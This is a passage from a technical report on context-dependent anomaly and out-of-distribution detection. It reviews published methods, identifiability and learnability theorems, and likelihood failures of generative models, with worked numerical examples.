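*Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2023) uses knowledge of the nuisance during training. It weights each image by p(y)/p(y | z), where y is the type of bird and z is the background, so that y and z are independent in the weighted data. If waterbirds and landbirds are equally common and 90 per cent of each are on their usual background, a waterbird on water has a weight of 0.56 and one on land has a weight of 5.

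For detectors that use the network's internal features, training includes a penalty that makes the features and the label jointly independent of the background. The penalty is applied only after reweighting because, in the original data, a feature that identifies waterbirds also predicts water, so forcing independence there would remove information about the birds.

With 70 per cent of birds on their usual background, reweighting raised the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.87, about two standard errors over four runs. Ming and colleagues tried five training methods designed to generalise to new environments, and none exceeded 0.83. Zhang and Ranganath obtained similar results when they used the border of each image instead of a background label. Either way, someone has to know that the background is a nuisance variable. Reweighting treats every pairing of bird and background as equally ordinary, so it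 is the wrong choice for finding landbirds at sea.

Carvalho and colleagues work without classes. They add a penalty that grows when normal data from different environments have different distributions in the detector's internal representation. They tested it on six detectors with three kinds of data. For Camelyon17, a set of tissue images, they trained on images from three hospitals and tested tumour detection on images from two others. In their version of the bird data, waterbirds were normal and landbirds anomalous, and the training set had 3,498 images with land backgrounds and 184 with water. For Fashion-MNIST, they altered up to four properties of clothing pictures, such as hue and texture.

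The table averages the AUROCs in their results over the detectors, of which Fashion-MNIST had five.

| Test | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue, two new hospitals | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Birds on water | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Birds on land | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Clothes, four properties changed | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Clothes, unchanged | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The gains are consistent but modest, and on the unchanged clothes three of the five detectors became slightly worse. Carvalho and colleagues also report a test on handwritten digits and one with two training hospitals. The tables for these two tests contain identical numbers, so at least one table must be wrong. The averages above exclude both tests.

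*Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader test, comparing its method, SPROD, with 11 existing detectors on five image data sets. SPROD needs class labels but no background labels. It averages the features of each class and sets aside the training images that are closer to another class's average, since these probably have the other class's typical background. It then computes a separate average for each group of images it set aside. An image's anomaly score is its distance to the nearest average.

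SPROD had a mean AUROC of 0.85, against 0.80 for the next best detector, a nearest-neighbour method that measures distance to the closest training images. Most of the advantage came from two data sets. Compared with the best existing detector on each data set, SPROD's mean gain was 0.02. On the bird data, the nearest-neighbour detector reached 0.986, so existing methods can avoid the problem there. The hardest test used photographs of bald men, with classifiers trained on hair colour. SPROD's AUROC was only 0.62, and it missed 94 per cent of these images at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still lists backgrounds as a source of error when detectors use features from the whole image.

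SPROD uses the nearest average, so it in effect scores an image under every known background and keeps the lowest score. As described earlier, this hides contextual anomalies, but it is appropriate when the background is a nuisance variable, because an object that is normal on one background should be normal on all of them.

### Conditioning or invariance?

Wilkinghoff and colleagues object that invariance may remove information that a detector needs. This happens in the heart-rate example if a detector uses a cut-off of 102 to guess the activity from the reading, then converts the reading to a Z-score for that activity. The Z-scores of normal readings have almost exactly the same distribution in both activities, so they would satisfy an invariance penalty. But a resting rate of 130 is classified as exercise and gets a Z-score of −0.8, which looks normal.

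The same problem arises with a learned representation in the museum example. If the environments are day and night, normal images differ in both brightness and who is present. Penalizing every difference tends to make the network ignore both, although only brightness is a nuisance. Carvalho and colleagues also found that too strong a penalty reduces performance, and warn that in the extreme case the network could map every input to the same value.

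The objection does not apply to the tissue samples, because the stain should not affect the diagnosis. An invariant detector also has practical advantages there, because it requires the hospital's identity only during training and can be applied to a new hospital. A detector that conditions on the hospital would have no normal records from the new one.

Both approaches depend on what the anomaly affects. Carvalho and colleagues can compare environments only on normal data, and they conjecture that this is enough if the anomaly does not influence the nuisance features. A good context must meet a similar condition. If a disease changed how tissue absorbed the stain, removing colour could hide the disease, just as conditioning on the second bearing hides a coolant failure.

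When a variable has both roles, a detector can handle each role separately. In the museum, it could remove the effect of lighting from the image and then judge who is present given the hour. The detector then needs the hour as an input at decision time, which invariance alone does not require.

### The cost of more context

Each added context variable leaves fewer normal examples per context. Ten yes-or-no variables define 1,024 contexts, so 10,000 normal records average about ten per context, which is too few to set a reliable threshold at a low false-alarm rate.

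A regression shares data between contexts, but irrelevant variables still add error. Suppose the engineer has 30 normal records and predicts X by linear regression. With k context variables, all normally distributed, the average squared prediction error is

σ² (1 + 1/n)(n − 2)/(n − k − 2),

where n is the number of records and σ² is the variance that remains when the regression coefficients are known exactly. With the second bearing as the only context, wear stands out by 3.5 times the typical prediction error. Adding 9 irrelevant variables reduces this to 2.9, and adding 19 reduces it to 1.9, which is little better than using no context.

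Conditioning on relevant variables can hide a fault, even with unlimited data. If the engineer conditions on ten other bearings that share the first bearing's coolant, wear in the first bearing stands out by 4.8 standard deviations, but a coolant failure stands out by only 0.1.

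## What if the context has to be inferred?

Often nobody records the context. A heart monitor may store the pulse but not the wearer's activity, and a factory microphone may have no link to the machine's controls. A detector then has to estimate the context from the observation itself, other sensors, or patterns in the training data. Derivations and numbers below are original unless a source is named, and the numerical examples are invented.

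### One marginal, many conditionals

Suppose that two contexts are equally common and that the pooled readings follow an equal mixture of N(−2,1) and N(2,1). There are many ways to divide this mixture between the contexts, including these two:

- **Separate components:** readings follow N(−2,1) in context 1 and N(2,1) in context 2.
- **Shared mixture:** readings follow the whole mixture in both contexts.

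A reading of 2 in context 1 is four standard deviations from the mean if the contexts have separate components, which gives it a density of 0.00013. If they share a mixture, the reading lies at one of the two peaks and has a density of 0.20. The pooled data have the same distribution in both cases, so no amount of pooled data can show whether the reading is an anomaly.

Bayes' rule shows how much freedom remains:

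p(x | c) = p(c | x) p(x) / p(c).

Pooled data determine p(x), but p(c | x) could be any function of x that stays between 0 and 1 and averages to p(c). The density of a reading in context c can therefore be anything from 0 to p(x)/p(c). For the reading of 2, that range is 0 to 0.40.

### Guessing the context from the observation

Suppose we know that the components are separate and want a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent in each context, but have to guess the context of each new reading. The normal range is from −3.96 to −0.04 in context 1 and from 0.04 to 3.96 in context 2.

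A detector that uses the best-fitting context accepts any reading in either range. Its false-alarm rate is low, at 2.9 per cent. But if a fault in context 1 makes the readings follow N(2,1), it catches only 2.9 per cent of them, whereas a detector with the correct context would catch 98 per cent. A detector that uses the worst-fitting context accepts only readings in both ranges, so it flags everything because the ranges do not overlap.

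Computing the probability of each context with Bayes' rule does not help. For a reading x, the odds in favour of context 2 are e^(4x) to 1. At x = 2, they are about 3,000 to 1, and they grow as the reading moves further from the normal range of context 1. A larger fault therefore makes the detector assign a higher probability to the wrong context.

### Separate evidence about the context

The remedy is to infer the context from evidence e that does not include x, such as an accelerometer that records movement. If x and e are independent within each context, then

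p(x | e) = Σ p(c | e) p(x | c).

The heart rate of the person from earlier follows N(70, 8²) at rest and N(140, 12²) during exercise. Suppose the accelerometer data give a 99 per cent probability that they are resting. The density is then 0.00023 at 130 beats per minute and 0.0022 at 90, so 90 ranks as more normal than 130, the reverse of the ranking under the marginal density.

A reading that is typical of another context can raise an alarm only if the evidence makes that context about as improbable as a false alarm, so the lower the false-alarm rate, the stronger the evidence must be. If only fast heart rates count as extreme, the tail probability of a heart rate of 130 is 0.8 times the probability of exercise. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the detector will therefore flag the reading only if the probability of exercise given the accelerometer data is below about 1.25 per cent.

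Using p(x | e) also controls the false-alarm rate only on average over the contexts that are possible given the evidence. If there is a 99 per cent chance that the person is resting, a threshold of 104 beats per minute gives an average false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. But it flags about one in 100,000 readings if the person is resting and nearly all of them if they are exercising.

Using the heart rate as additional evidence about the activity brings back the earlier problem. In the two-component example, if separate evidence favours context 1 by 99 to 1, including the reading of 2 changes the odds to about 30 to 1 in favour of context 2.

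Separate evidence can also resolve the original ambiguity. Suppose one signal means that context 1 has a probability of 90 per cent and another means that it has a probability of 10 per cent. Let p₁(x) and p₂(x) be the densities of the readings that accompany these signals. Each is a known mixture of the two unknown conditional densities, so we can solve for them:

p(x | context 1) = [0.9 p₁(x) − 0.1 p₂(x)] / 0.8.

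At x = 2, this gives 0.00013 if the components are separate and 0.20 if the contexts share the mixture. We can therefore learn p(x | c) without a perfect record of the context, as long as we know how often the evidence is wrong. However, 0.00013 is the difference between two nearly equal numbers, so a 1 per cent error in p₁(2) would change it by more than three times its size. This makes the method poor at estimating the tails on which low false-alarm rates depend.

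### What a wrong context costs

Many systems choose a single context ĉ and apply its threshold. Suppose that each context's threshold gives a false-alarm rate of at most α in that context. Suppose also that ĉ is wrong with probability δ, independently of x given the true context. With probability 1 − δ, the detector applies the right threshold and raises a false alarm at most a fraction α of the time. With probability δ, it applies a wrong one, which could flag everything. Therefore

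false-alarm rate ≤ (1 − δ)α + δ.

For α = 1 per cent and δ = 5 per cent, the bound is 5.95 per cent. The false-alarm rate in the heart-rate example comes very close to this, because almost every normal resting rate is too slow for exercise. In such cases a stricter threshold cannot solve the problem, because the bound stays above δ however small α is. To guarantee a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the inferred context must be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time.

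The power falls from β to (1 − δ)β + δβ′, where β′ is the power with the wrong threshold. If a fault makes resting heart rates look like exercise, β is almost 1 and β′ is 0.01, so a 5 per cent error in the context reduces the power to about 95 per cent. In this example, the same error has a larger effect on the false-alarm rate, which it multiplies by six.

The value of δ can differ between contexts. For example, a wrist accelerometer that identifies the wearer's activity correctly 95 per cent of the time overall might misclassify every bicycle ride as rest, which would make the bound for cycling 100 per cent.

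Independence matters much more for power than for false alarms. Without it, a false alarm still requires either a normal reading that the correct threshold would flag or a wrong context, so the rate is at most α + δ. Power has no similar guarantee, because the error rate on normal readings may not indicate the error rate on anomalies. For example, the earlier cut-off of 102 beats per minute is almost always right for normal readings but wrong for every resting rate of 130.

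Faults can break the independence even with a separate sensor. If a person collapses while running, the accelerometer shows that they are still, so the detector compares their heart rate with normal resting rates. Someone might also deliberately report a false context, and no error rate measured on honest reports would reveal this.

### When training data reveal hidden contexts

Assuming a suitable form for each conditional distribution removes the earlier ambiguity. If each context has a single Gaussian distribution, the two components of an equal mixture of N(−2,1) and N(2,1) must belong to different contexts. But this conclusion depends on the assumption. If both contexts instead shared the mixture, the model would fit the pooled data just as well but would wrongly flag half of the normal readings in each context.

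*Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2008) proves a result that needs no such form. It requires at least three measurements, or "views", that are independent of one another within each context. For a patient, these might be heart rate, movement and skin temperature. The joint distribution of the views then determines how common each context is and how each view is distributed within it, but not the contexts' names.

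The theorem also requires that the number of contexts be known and that each view's distributions in the different contexts be linearly independent. With two contexts, linear independence only requires each view's distribution to differ between them. With three or more, it also requires that no context's distribution be a weighted combination of the others.

Yes-or-no measurements show why two views are too few. With two contexts and two views, there are five unknowns: the proportion of data from one context and the probability of "yes" for each view in each context. The joint distribution of the views gives only three independent numbers, so many solutions fit. With three views, there are seven unknowns and seven independent numbers.

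However, infinitely many solutions can fit the data even when the data supply more numbers than there are unknowns. Allman and colleagues describe a known example with three contexts and four yes-or-no measurements, which supply 15 numbers for 14 unknowns. For r contexts, they prove that 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 yes-or-no measurements are enough to rule this out for all but exceptional parameter values, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Seven measurements are therefore enough for eight contexts, though fewer might do.

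A single sensor can sometimes supply all the views. Suppose a machine's next operating mode depends only on its current mode, and each reading depends only on the mode when it is taken. Then the past readings, the present reading and the future readings are independent of one another given the present mode. Allman and colleagues use this to prove that 2r − 1 consecutive readings are enough to identify r modes, again with rare exceptions and for readings with a finite number of possible values. Heart rate usually violates the assumption that readings depend only on the mode, because successive readings are correlated even within one activity.

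#### Continuous contexts

Some contexts, such as load or temperature, vary continuously. Many models represent an observation as a function of several hidden variables, and their designers hope that some of these will match the context and others the behaviour being judged. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that observations alone cannot guarantee such a match. If the hidden variables are independent, infinitely many other sets of variables mix all of them together and produce the same distribution of observations.

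For example, suppose that a machine's sound depends on its load L and its wear W, which are independent and follow N(0,1). The variables (L + W)/√2 and (L − W)/√2 are also independent and follow N(0,1), so a model could learn them instead. A fault that raises W by 5 standard deviations is a 5-standard-deviation anomaly given the true load. If the detector treats (L + W)/√2 as context, the fault shifts the remaining variable, (L − W)/√2, by only about 3.5 standard deviations, because half of the squared deviation is now in the context.

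The theorem does not rule out success on particular data sets with the right assumptions. But Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets, and found no reliable way to pick the good ones without labels. Random seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method.

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, avoid the impossibility result by adding an observed variable u, such as the time or a class label. Their main conditions are:

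- The hidden variables are independent given u, with distributions from a broad class called the exponential family.
- No two settings of the hidden variables produce the same observation, apart from noise.
- Changes in u alter the distributions in enough different ways. With five hidden variables whose means and variances both change, this requires at least 11 values of u.

Under some further technical conditions, unlimited data then determine the hidden variables, except for their order and a separate transformation of each. In a simulation with five hidden variables and 40 time segments, the model's estimates had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true values. Three models that did not use u failed to recover the hidden variables.

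The result does not apply when the hidden variables are normally distributed and u changes only their means, because the model can still mix them. Khemakhem and colleagues withdrew their claim that the theorem covers discrete observations after finding an error in the proof. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that the theory holds only in the limit of unlimited data, so an engineer cannot use it to work out how many records are needed.

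### Is a context without a name enough?

Most of these theorems leave the names of the contexts undetermined. This is harmless if the same model both infers the context and scores the observation. Swapping the names "1" and "2" does not change which normal readings the detector compares with a new one, so the tail probability stays the same. The scale of a continuous context does not matter either, because conditioning on a temperature gives the same result in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

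When information passes between systems, context names must be matched to the detector's numbered contexts. For example, if a nurse enters "exercise", that entry must be matched to the right number. Retraining can also swap the numbers, so old thresholds could end up attached to the wrong contexts. A few labelled records from each context are usually enough to match the names to the numbers.

The model may also find the wrong kind of context, which is a more serious problem. The strongest division in a set of heart rates might be between two patients rather than between rest and exercise. Wilkinghoff and colleagues warn that without further constraints, conditioning is "statistically, but not semantically, identifiable". In the machine example, even a model that separates load from wear perfectly does not show which of them is the context. If the engineer chooses wear, the detector will treat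 every worn machine as normal for its level of wear.

### Do large models infer context by themselves?

A larger model can help only if its input shows the context, as in the earlier example of a video with a visible clock. Even then, whether the model uses the context depends on what information its training preserves and how it computes the score.

Mishra, Stricker and Rambach (2026), in *Conditional Compatibility Learning for Context-Dependent Anomaly Detection*, prove that a model cannot use context that is missing from its representation of an image. If a network represents a runner on a track and the same runner on a motorway by the same numbers, any decision based on those numbers must be the same for both images, however large the model that makes it. The proof does not show that real networks lose this information.

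Mishra and colleagues tested this on 1,026 real photographs, 479 of which showed a subject in an unsuitable place. They adapted CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, to represent the subject and its surroundings separately. They trained the resulting detector, CC-CLIP, on synthetic images that included labelled anomalies. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
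| CLIP, unchanged | 0.41 |
| InternVL-1B, a small vision-language model | 0.45 |
| Best earlier detector based on CLIP | 0.62 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model | 0.73 |
| CC-CLIP | 0.80 |

According to the paper, CLIP's failure confirms the theorem. But if CLIP's representation contained no information about the anomalies, its AUROC should be close to 0.5, and the actual AUROC of 0.41 is about five standard errors below that. Reversing the scores would give 0.59, so the representation does retain some information, but the scoring uses it badly.

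Qwen2-VL-2B is better evidence for implicit learning. It had no training for this task, yet it beat every earlier detector that they trained for it. They caution that its original training data may have included the test photographs. Both vision-language models are very small by 2026 standards, so their results do not show what the largest models can do.

Another approach is to supply examples of normal behaviour in the current context. *ICAD-LLM* (2025) defines a detector that compares each new sample with a set of normal reference samples and raises an alarm if they differ too much. The context doesn't have to be labelled, because the reference samples show what is normal.

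A model may still ignore the reference. Lan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Anlu*, explain that this happens if the training anomalies are recognisable without it. They therefore pair the same sensor recording with two references. For example, a missing pulse is an anomaly if the reference has a pulse in every cycle, but it is normal if the reference sometimes skips one. A detector that ignores the reference must give the missing pulse the same anomaly probability p in both cases. Its average training loss is then

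−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p) ≥ log 2,

which is no better than always answering 50 per cent. To do better, the model has to use the reference.

Lan and colleagues added this kind of training to an existing anomaly detector and tested it on 350 recordings. They measured accuracy with VUS-PR, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of anomalies found with the share of alarms that are correct. The original detector scored 0.542 and the new one 0.607. When they replaced the reference with zeros, the new detector's score fell to 0.499.

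The fall shows that the detector uses the reference, but it may exaggerate the benefit, because a flat line of zeros is an odd example of normal behaviour. A reference from a different operating mode would test more directly whether the detector uses the context. The experiment also has no version trained without the paired references, so it does not show how much they contributed.

Someone must also choose a reference from the right context. Lan and colleagues use the start of each recording, which contains known anomalies in 35 of the 350 cases. If the machine has since changed mode, the reference describes the wrong context. A larger model cannot correct this unless the new recording also shows which mode the machine is in.

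## Does conditioning cure the other faults of anomaly scores?

A detector given the right context can still produce poor anomaly scores, because conditioning only changes the reference from p(x) to p(x | c). We can test whether conditioning cures a fault by checking whether the fault occurs when all the data come from a single context. In that case p(x | c) and p(x) are the same, so any fault that remains can also occur within each context of a conditional detector. The derivations and numbers below are original unless a source is named.

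### High likelihoods for foreign images

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (*Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, 2019) trained two generative models, Glow and PixelCNN++, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They computed the likelihood of images from other sets, such as the house numbers in SVHN. Both models usually gave house numbers a higher likelihood than their own training images. Low likelihood, used as an anomaly score, had an AUROC of 0.083, far worse than guessing.

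Their explanation is that simple images get high likelihoods whatever they show. To test this, they took images of random noise and averaged the pixels over larger and larger blocks, until each image was a single colour. The likelihood rose at each step. Across all their data sets, the likelihood under the CIFAR-10 models also correlated negatively with the size of the image file after lossless compression, with a coefficient below −0.9.

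They therefore subtract the compressed size L(x), measured in bits:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x).

A compressor that uses L(x) bits to encode an image x in effect assigns it a probability of 2^(−L(x)), so S is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. This probability takes the place of the anomaly density q in the Neyman–Pearson ratio. The table lists some of Glow's AUROCs.

| Test images | Low likelihood | Corrected score S |
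|---|---|---|
| Single colours | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.08 | 0.95 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Photographs of other classes (CIFAR-100) | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| New CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.56 | 0.62 |

The AUROC in the last row should be 0.5, because these images come from the same distribution as the training data. Serrà and colleagues compared each test set with the images the model had trained on, so part of every AUROC may reflect overfitting. This matters little for house numbers but a lot for CIFAR-100, where S has an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.62 for the images in the last row, which are not anomalous.

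Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, start instead from typical sets. The centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian has the highest density, but almost no observations lie near it. They compare three tests on models trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the anomalies. The first flags low likelihoods, and the second flags likelihoods far from the normal median in either direction. The third, a "white noise" test, predicts each pixel from earlier ones and flags images whose prediction errors are correlated.

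| Test | AUROC, PixelCNN++ | AUROC, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Low likelihood | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Unusual likelihood | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| White noise | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The Gaussian, a multivariate normal distribution fitted to the pixels, fails in the same way as the neural network, so the failure does not require a deep model. Typicality is not a complete remedy, because the two-sided test lowered PixelCNN++'s AUROC from 0.88 to 0.77 when the anomalies were faces. Wang and colleagues also warn that even the simple linear white noise test can separate the standard data sets, so success on them does not show that a model recognises what is in a picture.

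The two explanations are compatible, as a small model shows. Suppose that each pixel in a row equals the one before it plus independent noise from N(0, σ²). Given the first pixel, the log-density of the row is

constant − Σ (difference between neighbours)² / (2σ²).

A row of one colour has no differences, so it has the highest density. It also compresses to almost nothing, and it is atypical because the squared differences in normal rows average σ². If σ depends on the weather and the detector knows the weather, this row still has the highest density in every kind of weather. Comparing scores only within a context does not help either, because every normal row has an anomaly score at least as high.

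A third explanation is estimation error. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) reject the typical-set explanation as implausible and argue that minimal errors in the estimated density can make detection fail even if normal and anomalous images do not overlap.

Suppose a model of photographs wrongly reserves a billionth of its probability for house numbers. This lowers its average log-likelihood on photographs by about a billionth, too little to notice. But the log-likelihood it gives a house number is only 30 bits lower than a model made for house numbers would give. If house numbers take 1,000 fewer bits to describe than photographs, their log-likelihood under the photograph model is still 970 bits higher than that of photographs. A separate model for each context can make the same error.

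### Images with the wrong label

CIFAR-10 pools ten classes, so the missing context might be the class. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) tested models that are given the class. They used a version of Glow that maps images to a space with a separate Gaussian for each class, so it gives a likelihood p(x | c) for any image and label. For every test image, they computed the likelihood with the correct label and with the most probable wrong label under the model.

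A conditional detector should flag a cat labelled as a dog. But giving an image the wrong label lowered its likelihood by much less than likelihoods vary between images, so the mislabelled images did not stand out. This happened even when the model was a fairly good classifier, with the best version correctly classifying 84 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images.

Fetaya and colleagues explain how both can be true. A model can be 99.999 per cent sure of one class out of ten if the correct label raises the log-likelihood by only about 20 bits over each of the others. An image in their CIFAR-10 experiments takes about 10,900 bits in total. In those experiments, 21 per cent of normal test images failed the detection threshold, which implies that they took at least 1,400 bits more than the average.

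If the likelihoods were normally distributed with that spread, their standard deviation would be about 1,800 bits, and a drop of 20 bits would give an AUROC of 0.503. With the false-alarm rate set at 5 per cent within each class, the detector would satisfy conditional validity but flag only 5.1 per cent of wrong labels, which makes it useless for finding them.

Training by maximum likelihood does little to stop a model from ignoring the label, because with ten classes this loses at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits per image. When Fetaya and colleagues trained a PixelCNN++ with a separate component for each class in the usual way, it classified only 25 per cent of images correctly. Giving classification more weight in training raised accuracy to 86 per cent but worsened the likelihood by about 890 bits per image.

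They trace the problem to variation unrelated to the class, such as the pose of a cat. To test this, they put handwritten digits on backgrounds cut from CIFAR-10. The digits remained easy to classify, with 98 per cent accuracy, but the likelihoods now behaved as they did on CIFAR-10. For example, a blend of two real images from different classes should be improbable. The model accepted every stage of the blend for only 0.5 per cent of pairs of plain digits, but for all 1,179 pairs of CIFAR-10 photographs, and the photograph blends had slightly higher likelihoods than the real images.

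The fault here lies in the score more than in what the model has learned. With exact densities and classes that never look alike, a cat would have a density of zero under the label "dog". A learned density has a finite gap, which the variation between images swamps. Dividing by p(x) removes this variation and leaves

p(x | c) / p(x) = p(c | x) / p(c),

the ratio that an earlier section found to be best for observations paired with the wrong context. A simple version raises an alarm whenever the given label is not the model's first choice. With 84 per cent accuracy, it flags 16 per cent of correct labels and 84 per cent of the wrong labels in this test, which is an AUROC of 0.84 from the same model and the same images.

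This ratio has the opposite weakness because it cancels out how unusual the image itself is. If the model confidently classifies an image of a house number as a truck, the ratio doesn't flag that image when its label is "truck". Detecting both kinds of anomaly requires two scores.

These models date from 2019, but likelihoods from newer ones can also mislead. Li and colleagues, whose 2025 critique of OOD detection was cited earlier, tested a Diffusion Transformer, an image generator that learns to remove noise. They used its training loss as the score, which detected photographs of plants and animals reasonably well but failed badly on photographs of textures. The test used foreign images, not wrong labels, so it bears on the first fault but doesn't show whether newer generators can be used to detect a wrong class.

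### Uncertainty and feature distance

Most OOD detectors for images use a classifier instead of a density. Some flag images that the classifier is unsure how to classify. Others flag images whose features, the numbers in the network's last hidden layer, are far from those of the training images. Li and colleagues argue that neither uncertainty nor feature distance measures whether an image came from another distribution.

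In their simplest example, they trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95 per cent accuracy, and then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, and its features for the two were almost the same. A standard detector based on the distance to the nearest class had an AUROC of 0.537.

Li and colleagues measured how often this happens in larger networks with an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on the features of both normal and foreign images. A real detector has no foreign images to learn from, so the oracle indicates how much information the features contain. On a difficult set of new classes, the oracle's error, measured as one minus the AUROC, was more than 5 per cent even with the largest network tested, which was trained on internet-scale data. They call this error irreducible, which is too strong, because a nonlinear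 classifier might extract more from the same features.

A second experiment shows how not knowing the anomalies limits a detector. It used foreign images to choose the directions in feature space in which distance was most informative, which raised the distance score's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one foreign data set made the detector worse on others, so no choice was right for all of them.

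Uncertainty fails as an anomaly score for a different reason. A photograph of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse may fit several classes, so the classifier is unsure about a normal image. When Li and colleagues used uncertainty to separate such images from images of new classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. A classifier can also be sure of the wrong class. Across 14 networks and three foreign data sets, a detector based on the classifier's highest class probability missed 66.5 per cent of foreign images at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

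A score can help detect foreign images even if it doesn't directly measure whether an image is foreign. With the largest network, a related score missed 34 per cent of the texture images at the same false-alarm rate, far fewer than most other scores did. These scores can work when foreign images happen to confuse the classifier or have unusual features, but training doesn't guarantee either.

A class label helps with some of these errors. Suppose each image arrives with a label, and the detector measures the image's distance to that class instead of to the nearest one. The detector then flags a dog labelled "truck", which is far from the trucks, but it can still miss a dog labelled "cat", which is as close to the cats as before.

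The label can reveal a mismatch between known classes, but no detector can recover a distinction that the features don't preserve, as in the earlier example of the runner on the motorway.

### No detector works against every anomaly

Choosing better features requires some idea of the anomalies, and so does choosing any detector. Suppose the person whose resting heart rate follows N(70, 8²) has a broken monitor that always shows 70. A detector that flags low densities gives each reading the lowest possible anomaly score. One that flags readings between 69.5 and 70.5 catches every reading from the broken monitor, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, but it does not flag a resting rate of 130.

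Let φ(x) be the probability that a detector raises an alarm on observation x, and let α be its average over normal observations. If φ varies among normal observations, it must be below α for some of them. If a fault produces only those observations, the detector catches it with probability below α, which is worse than raising alarms at random at rate α.

The only detectors whose power never falls below α are therefore those that flag each normal value with probability α. They can also flag every value that the normal process never produces, without raising the false alarm rate. The same argument holds when the context is known, with p(x | c) in place of p(x).

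Many faults in this argument are contrived, and a detector does not need to catch them all, so someone has to say which ones matter. Li and colleagues show that supplying examples only partly solves this. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It learned to reject bottles and cans, but not hamsters and mice.

### What normal data can teach

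Learning theory asks the same question about a learner that starts with no knowledge of the distributions. In the setting of Fang and colleagues, the learner receives records from the normal distribution and none from the anomalies. It then has to classify a mixture in which a share π of the records, which it does not know, are anomalous. Leaving aside errors about the normal classes, the risk of a detector is

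risk = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × miss rate.

Detection is learnable if some algorithm's risk approaches the lowest risk of any available detector, at a guaranteed rate, for every pair of normal and anomalous distributions considered.

Fang and colleagues prove that this requires a "linear condition". For every π, it must be true that

lowest risk = (1 − π) × lowest false-alarm rate + π × lowest miss rate.

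The left side is the risk of a single detector, even though different detectors may attain the two minima on the right. The condition therefore requires a detector, or a sequence of them, that comes as close as possible to both minima at once. It requires this because the training data look the same whatever π is, so the learner cannot trade one error against the other.

The condition fails easily. Suppose normal readings are uniform between 0 and 10 and anomalies are uniform between 5 and 15. A detector that accepts everything has no false alarms, and one that flags everything has no misses, so both minima are zero. But when π is one half, readings between 5 and 10 are equally likely to be normal or anomalous, so every detector has a risk of at least 0.25.

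From this, Fang and colleagues derive their main impossibility theorem. If any pair of distributions is possible, detection is not learnable with any set of detectors that offers a real choice. Even if normal and anomalous values are separate, detection remains unlearnable when the detectors have a finite VC dimension (a limit on their flexibility) and can accept infinitely many values. In ordinary supervised learning, a finite VC dimension normally makes learning possible.

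These theorems concern the best total error, so they do not rule out a guaranteed false-alarm rate. A threshold set on held-out normal data can still keep false alarms at 5 per cent, but there is no guarantee that the learner's misses are as few as possible.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find that some of the impossibility comes from requiring that a number of records fixed in advance be enough for every pair of distributions. They call detection that meets this requirement **uniformly** learnable. Detection is **non-uniformly** learnable if the algorithm always stops and reaches the required accuracy, but may need more records for some distributions than for others. The table gives their results for data with two or more variables.

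| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal and anomalous regions are separate | No | No |
| A known minimum distance lies between them | Yes | If the normal region has a known maximum size |
| They are separate, and one density has a known degree of smoothness | Yes | If the normal region has a known maximum size |
| They are separate, and the normal region is convex | No | No |
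| The same, and normal data have a density | Yes | No |

The result in the first row disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. To see why separation is too weak, suppose normal readings fill the range from 0 to 1 except for one gap, where the faults fall. If the gap can be arbitrarily narrow, no finite number of records is enough to distinguish it from the ordinary spaces between neighbouring readings.

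Knowing a minimum distance τ between faults and normal readings solves this. The learner accepts any reading within τ of a training record, since such a reading can never be a fault, and flags the rest. Its false-alarm rate falls towards zero as the training records fill the normal region.

If the region's size is known, we can calculate how many records are enough. If we divide the region into K cells so small that any two points in a cell are within τ of each other, a false alarm can occur only when a reading falls in a cell with no records. The expected false-alarm rate after n records is then at most K/(en), where e is about 2.718. For one variable with a range of 100 and τ = 1, there are 100 cells, and about 3,700 records guarantee an expected rate of at most 1 per cent. For three such variables, the same calculation gives more than 5 million cells and about 190 million records.

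Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work better in practice than the earlier theory implied because real data have properties like those in the table. This is plausible, but they do not test it on real data.

### A separate problem for each context

Neither paper on learnability deals with contexts, but some of their results still apply if each context is treated as a separate detection problem. The steps below are this report's own derivation.

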